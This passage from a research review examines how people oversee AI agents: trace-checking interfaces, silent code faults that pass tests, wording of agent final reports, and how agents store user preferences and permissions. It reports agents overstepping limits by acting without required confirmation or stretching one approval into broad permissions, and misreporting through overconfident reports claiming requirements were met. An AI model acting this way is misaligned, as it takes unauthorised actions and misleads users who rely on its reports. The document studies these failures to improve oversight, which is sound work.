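The third study combined the more successful parts. Its interface listed requirements and assumptions beneath the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement got a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if there was too little information to tell, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent based on GPT-5, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

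Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The estimate is uncertain enough that the new interface may not have saved any time. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The ordinary trace did slightly worse only because participants using it also rejected two right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

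The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, which made the false claim more convincing. One participant complained that a tick left no room for doubt. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

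All participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who have only the summary and half a minute to spare.

### Showing the pages that matter

*HANSEL* takes the user straight to the evidence rather than describing it in a summary. To see how much of a trace a user needs, Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 traces from web agents. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three of those steps helped show how the agent reached its answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

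HANSEL uses a language model to choose the web pages that support an agent's answer. It opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place and highlights the relevant parts. In one task, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park instead. With an ordinary link, the user might have to set up the search again. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page, keeping the student filter and the sorting by price.

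About 80% of the pages HANSEL selected were relevant, and it found 86% of the pages it should have selected. The 14% it missed are the greater worry, because a user who sees a neat set of pages may not think to look for more.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks. For another four, they used a more ordinary display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. They had access to the full trace with both. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit a correct answer, so they had to fix the errors as well as notice them.

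| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant's answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort when the participant's answer was correct (out of 7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy was not. Of the tasks they got right using HANSEL, participants finished half without leaving the program, while with the ordinary display they nearly always opened a separate browser. Some used the selected pages to start their own investigation. Others checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

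HANSEL and the interface in the third trace study both made people more confident without clearly helping them catch more errors, but neither experiment was large enough to rule out a useful improvement. Participants judged 24 wrong answers with each interface in one experiment and 28 in the other. A simple comparison would need about 170 per interface to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%.

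Saving 38 seconds is still valuable if people catch as many errors as before, but their extra confidence may lead them to check less next time. These participants knew that researchers were watching them and wanted correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether that would happen.

Showing selected pages can also reveal that an answer has no evidence behind it. When someone asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia, an agent answered from prior knowledge rather than from a page it had visited. HANSEL would have no page to show for such an answer, and that absence is a better warning to the user than a fluent explanation.

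### When the tests pass

Programmers seem to have an easier way to check an agent's work, because they can run it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least some Python. Each did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent fault that the tests did not detect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

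Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Most people who missed the fault had made some attempt to check. The table shows how far participants got.

| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
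|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults in other ways. The biggest drop was between the tasks where participants checked at all and those where they checked something specific. In 23 tasks, they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

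A final report could suggest that test. "All 14 tests pass" encourages the programmer to stop checking. "All 14 tests pass, but none of them includes a refund" is only a few words longer and shows the programmer what to try next. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly recommend that agents make clear what a passed test establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, but they have not tried this. The approach also depends on the agent noticing the gap, and an agent that forgot about refunds while writing the code may forget them again while writing the report. A separate program that compares the tests with the list of requirements might be better at finding such gaps.

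After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 51% of silent faults in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that people should find out when they have approved something faulty. Many users of agents never do.

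A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this needs a larger experiment.

The results varied widely by task and by person. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the refund task but only 8% in another. The study had only seven advanced programmers, who fixed 57%, and six beginners, who fixed 17%. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the faults, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of faults programmers catch at work.

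### Reviewing work that someone else wrote

Professional developers take some of the same shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also assumed that the agent had followed its plan, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when they did not know enough to judge. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

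Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line, because colleagues who had to make decisions about the system would expect him to know how the code worked. Several accepted more risk with a prototype than with code that people depended on. This fits the cost-benefit account, though developers can only judge how much checking to do if the agent's report makes clear what is at stake.

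The interviewees said that reviewing an agent's code was slow because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and coding agents have changed since the summer of 2025, so the interviewees' descriptions of the work are more useful than any estimate of how common each shortcut is.

Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, uses "oversight burden" to mean the effort of reviewing, testing, repairing and integrating an AI's output, and argues that this effort can cancel out the time saved by generating code quickly. The argument is plausible, but the column doesn't measure review time, so it doesn't show how often the burden exceeds the saving. Seven of its eight sources are opinion pieces by practitioners.

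Some of the reviewing seems avoidable. When a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees felt they had to review everything again. Suppose a change has 400 lines and the developer reads 20 lines a minute. The first review takes 20 minutes, and rereading everything after each of three corrections brings the total to 80 minutes. If each correction affects only 20 lines and the developer can see which ones, the total is 23 minutes.

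The list of changed lines should come from software that compares the old and new versions of the code, because the agent's own description may leave out a change it made by accident. The developer may still need to read some unchanged code that depends on the new lines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact list of changes but may never have seen the riskiest decisions. Even a short report should therefore include those decisions.

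### Rewriting a final report

Suppose an agent has answered the aquarium question for a family with two adults, a 5-year-old and a 2-year-old. The prices here are invented. The agent writes:

> I've completed a comprehensive analysis of your aquarium options! I started by finding the aquarium's official website and carefully reviewing every membership level. The Family Pass is the best fit for your family, and it also includes 10% off in the café and early entry on Sundays. I added one to the basket to confirm the full price of $260. Next I opened the ticket page, which took a while to load, so I refreshed it and tried again. Adult tickets cost $35 and children under 4 get in free. For your 5-year-old I used a typical price of $25. Four visits would therefore cost 4 × (2 × $35 + $25) = $380. I double-checked this calculation and verified that the answer meets all your requirements: ✓ two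 adults ✓ two children ✓ four visits ✓ annual pass. Based on this research, you'll save $120 by buying the pass. Let me know if you'd like me to look at other attractions, plan your visits or compare memberships!

The agent puts the answer near the end and mentions its guess about the child's ticket as if it were another price. The user could also easily miss the pass in the basket. A better version has five parts.

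| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Result | The family pass costs $260 and would save you about $120 over four visits. |
| Unmet requirements | I couldn't find the price of a ticket for your 5-year-old, so I guessed $25. If that ticket is free, you'd save only $20. |
| Assumptions | I used the standard adult price of $35. Local residents pay $30, which would cut the saving to $80. If you're residents and the 5-year-old gets in free, day tickets would be $20 cheaper than the pass. |
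| Evidence | Price of the pass (link). Adult ticket prices (link). 4 × (2 × $35 + $25) = $380. |
| Side effects | There's a family pass in your basket on the aquarium's website. I haven't paid for it. |

This is about a third shorter, although it adds the price for residents, which the first version left out.

The main thing to cut from the agent's final report is the account of how it searched. The user doesn't need to know that a page loaded slowly, and a description of a sensible-sounding process can make a wrong answer more convincing. The full trace should still be one click away, because participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* liked it least overall but ranked it best for checking an answer.

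The new version drops "comprehensive", "carefully" and "double-checked" because the user can't verify them. They make the answer sound more certain without giving any reason to believe it. It also drops the four ticks, which repeat things the user asked for and don't concern the missing price. The only requirement the new version mentions is the one the agent failed to meet.

The details about the café discount and early entry are true, but the user asked about the cost of tickets. Including them also makes the pass seem more attractive just before the user decides whether to buy it. Anyone who cares about such benefits can follow the link to the pass. The closing offer adds three suggestions for the user to read, and someone who wants another comparison can ask for one.

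The calculation stays so that the user can change a price and recalculate the answer. It comes after the guess because people tend to check arithmetic first. Here the arithmetic is right and the $25 is the uncertain part, so a user who checked only the arithmetic would be reassured without having checked the $25.

The agent says how each doubt affects the answer, so that the user can decide whether to look into it. A family from another state can ignore the residents' price. For local residents, whether to buy the pass depends on the price of the child's ticket. The agent has to consider the two doubts together to discover this, because neither alone would make day tickets cheaper than the pass.

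The agent should leave out assumptions that wouldn't change what the user does. For example, it assumed that the aquarium would not raise its prices by a few cents during the year. A list of 20 such points would hide the assumption about residents. If several assumptions matter, the agent should put the one with the largest effect first, as one participant in the trace studies suggested.

Side effects need their own line because the user may need to act on them even when the answer is right. Here the user may want to empty the basket or finish the purchase. The first version mentions the basket only in the explanation of how the agent confirmed a price, so a reader who skips the explanation would not learn about it.

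Nobody has tested this form. The interface in the third trace study showed requirements, assumptions and evidence, and people still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. Before adopting the new form, a designer could give users both versions of reports with known errors and compare how many errors they catch, how long they take and how confident they are when they miss one. Some of the errors should be ones the agent has not listed as assumptions, because people may not look beyond a tidy list.

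## Adjusting to each user's preferences and experience

Two people may give an agent the same task, but one wants a single line when the work is finished and the other wants to know how the agent reached its answer. An agent that learned these preferences would not repeat its questions, as the email assistant did, but it could also wrongly learn to stop asking when it should ask.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li and colleagues list 14 features of an agent's behaviour that a user might want to change. Four of them greatly affect how much the user has to read and answer.

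| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Length | The answer and little else, or the answer with background, caveats or alternatives |
| Technical level | Technical terms without definitions, or an explanation of each new term |
| Questions about missing details | None (the agent uses sensible defaults), all in one message, or one at a time |
| Standing approval | Ask before every change, ask only before important or outside actions, or act and report afterwards |

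Most of the research that Li and colleagues reviewed found that the best setting depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. In one experiment they cite, by Schott and colleagues, a chatbot advised people on buying a laptop. Novices felt they learned more when it explained each technical term in a sentence, while the explanations made no difference to experts' ratings. An agent that doesn't know how much the user knows should therefore include the short explanation. A user's experience with agents is a poor guide to what they know about a subject, since someone who uses a coding agent every day may know nothing about tax.

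A preference the user has stated is the clearest sign of how much they want to be told or asked, though it may be out of date. A past answer shows what the user wanted once. A correction such as "just give me the number" is stronger evidence than a past answer, because the user took the trouble to object, but it may apply only to that reply.

Interruptions are harder to interpret because users interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by apparent cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. An agent that responded to every interruption by asking more questions would often annoy users who had stopped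 it for being slow.

### What experienced users do differently

The same study compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

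Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval in 11%.

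The figures don't show that individual users changed their habits. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve Claude's actions automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the product and everyone else stays, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing a setting. Similarly, if experienced users' turns are twice as long and the chance of an interruption in any given minute stays the same, the share of turns interrupted rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

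Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. It also acknowledges that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. The default has since changed on several plans, so a session without manual approval is now weaker evidence that the user chose to work that way.

Usage data also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. An attentive user and a tired one can both turn approvals off. Nor can the data show whether all of Claude's questions were necessary. The study could justify giving experienced users a better stop button, but not automatically removing confirmation requests after someone's fiftieth session.

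### Testing whether agents learn preferences

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could infer a preference from a user's behaviour. The researchers gave each simulated user one of 31 preferences, such as confirming each action or supplying all the details at the start. The user showed the preference in how it wrote, without stating it. The researchers took the tasks from an existing test of how well models use software tools and reworded them to leave more room for conversation. The agent had to make each explanation or confirmation request through a recorded tool, so the researchers could compare its behaviour with what the preference called for.

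Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempted 283 tasks, first with only generic instructions and then with an earlier conversation from which they had to infer the user's preference. The same four models judged the results. Adding the conversation raised the average score for matching the preference from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, and raised scores for the user's experience by 7.6%. The agents improved most on preferences about how much of their work to show, and less on those about initiative and handling errors. Efficiency remained the lowest-scoring part of the experience for every model.

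The second condition added both the conversation and the instruction to adapt, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Human input was also limited, with five volunteers rating 20 of the interactions. Their ratings broadly agreed with the models'.

A preference is easier to find in one conversation than across months of conversations. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the same four researchers spread evidence of each user's preferences over four months of simulated work and personal life. They based the users on anonymised characters from two television comedies. Each user had separate preferences for work and personal matters, and changed five of them after an agent's action had unwanted consequences.

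To find out why a notes file had helped the agents and three search systems had not, the researchers checked what the agents could see just before they chose. A relevant preference appeared in only 7 of 334 cases with the search systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the notes file. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All three systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it, and the agent wrongly chose to send unrequested messages again.

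When a user's work and personal preferences differed, agents with the notes file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. Only 18 preferences differed, so the drop is uncertain, but in 26.9% of cases the agents with the file applied the preference from one context to the other. They did better than agents without memory when preferences changed over time, choosing correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2%.

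When Li and colleagues put the correct setting directly in the prompt, every model chose it at least 96% of the time. This suggests storing a preference as an explicit setting, labelled with its context, and showing it to the agent when it makes the decision.

Even when the agents chose the correct settings, they did not always follow them. For five settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of correct choices led to satisfactory behaviour, compared with 95% for the other settings. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. A designer who offers a "short answers" setting should therefore measure the length of the answers as well as check that the agent received the setting.

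### Going against a user's stated wishes

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) surveyed how people react when a proactive agent, one that starts useful work without being asked, ignores their preferences. Thirty students and professionals, all familiar with language models and agents, read four simulated week-long logs and imagined being the user. The agents' work was correct in every log, but the logs differed in whether the agents asked first when the user wanted them to, and acted without asking when the user had told them to.

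In one log, the agent schedules revision for a language class. The user tells it to always get confirmation before adding a session or a reminder. On day 2 it asks, and the user replies, "Go ahead with this one." On day 4 it adds another session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session fits the calendar and does no harm.

Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had followed the user's wishes went against them, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent started following them again. In the logs where the agent followed the user's wishes, went against them and then followed them again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness.

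Participants also chose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left the work slightly incomplete. When the user had required approval, participants chose the incomplete work 68.3% of the time. When the user had told the agent to act alone, they chose it only 15% of the time. People seem to forgive a needless question more readily than an unauthorised action, but one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

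The participants were reading about someone else's week. At least one questionnaire page also reminded them of their earlier rating, which may have encouraged them to change it. The logs can't show how long the loss of trust would last in real use.

Besides overstepping, agents in the simulations that accompanied the survey made no valid attempt at 77% of the tasks the user had told them to do alone. That figure covers 23 combinations of models and agent software. For Claude Opus 5, it was 46%.

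Models acting as judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average trust score of 4.25 out of 5, although it matched the user's wishes about whether to ask or act only 52.4% of the time. Oh and colleagues conclude that such judges are too tolerant of this kind of mistake, which is a reason to be cautious about the experience scores in *PrefIx*.

### How one approval becomes many

The researchers scripted the agent's mistake on day 4, but a real agent could make the same mistake if it recorded "Go ahead with this one" in its notes and later shortened them several times to save space.

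| What the notes say | What the agent might then do without asking |
|---|---|
| The user approved a revision session on Wednesday at 8 p.m. | Nothing new |
| The user approves evening revision sessions | Fill every free evening |
| The user lets me add calendar events | Accept an invitation to a work dinner |
| The user doesn't want questions about routine matters | Email the class to say the user will miss it |

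Each line is a plausible summary of the one before, but the user agreed only to the first. Something similar happened in *Why Bother Me Again?*, where a model condensed old conversations into the notes file. In a personal conversation, one user had asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The file listed this request under a general heading, and three of the four models then applied it to work tasks every time, although the user wanted the opposite at work.

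A long run of approvals doesn't justify the broader notes either. A user who would refuse one such request in seven has about a 5% chance of approving 20 in a row. Even 20 careful approvals of revision sessions are no evidence of what the user wants for work dinners.

When an agent isn't sure whether an old permission covers a new action, it can use the same rule as for any other confirmation. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds and the user would answer it correctly. If removing an unwanted revision session takes a minute, the agent should ask before adding one when there is more than a 25% chance that the permission doesn't cover it. If sorting out an unwanted email to the class would take an hour, the agent should ask when that chance is above 0.4%. The survey suggests lowering both thresholds, because an unauthorised action also damages trust.

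### Rules for remembered permissions

None of these studies tested how an agent should store permissions. Their results, and the ways an approval can spread, support some practical rules.

A permission should name the action, the target, any limits and the context. For the language class, a suitable permission would be "Add 15-minute revision sessions to my personal calendar between 7 and 9 p.m. on free weekdays." An approval without words such as "always" or "from now on" should cover only one action. The agent can offer to remember the approval, but it should first show the user the exact wording and let them narrow it. It should never combine two permissions into a broader one. For example, permission to read the class list and permission to send reminders to the user do not together allow the agent to email the class.

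Each permission also needs an expiry date or event. The revision permission could end with the course. A permission to make payments might last for a month or a fixed number of payments, whichever comes first. It should lapse earlier if something it relied on changes, such as the recipient's bank details. To avoid repeated renewal requests, the agent can send one message listing the permissions about to expire, and let any the user doesn't renew lapse.

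The user should be able to see all current permissions in one place, with the date and the words that created each one. When the agent acts on a permission, its report should briefly mention the permission: "I added a session on Thursday at 7.30, under the permission you gave on 3 May." A user who doesn't remember giving it can follow a link to the record.

When a user withdraws permission, the agent should stop immediately, including any actions it has scheduled but not yet carried out. Saying "Stop adding sessions" should be enough, without having to change a setting. The agent should then report which future actions it has cancelled and which completed ones the user may want to undo. It also has to remove any notes based on the old permission, or a later summary could restore it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, agents with a notes file followed only about a quarter of the changes, so the software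 that runs the agent's actions should store and enforce permissions instead of relying on the model's memory.

### Preferred detail and catching errors

Adapting to users is safe only if they prefer information that helps them catch mistakes, and there are signs that they may not. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, people who answered questions with a language model's help were more accurate when the model expressed doubt in the first person, but they were also less confident in the model and less willing to act on its answers. In a word game studied by Xu and colleagues, people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that included expressions of doubt or certainty. An agent that adjusted its reports to maximise satisfaction might therefore remove the expressions of doubt that prompt people to check its work.

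Neither experiment let people choose how much detail they got. Researchers could test directly whether choice matters by asking people if they prefer short or long reports, giving half of them the kind they didn't choose, and comparing how many planted errors each group catches. Giving people the length they prefer might help, since someone who dislikes long reports may catch more errors in a short one that they actually read.

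Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to let users' preferences control the background, the technical level and the layout, but not whether the agent mentions an unmet requirement, an assumption the answer depends on or a side effect. Reports can still be very short. For example, an agent could tell a user who wants one-line answers about the aquarium, "The pass saves about $120, but I guessed the child's ticket price, and there's an unpaid pass in your basket."
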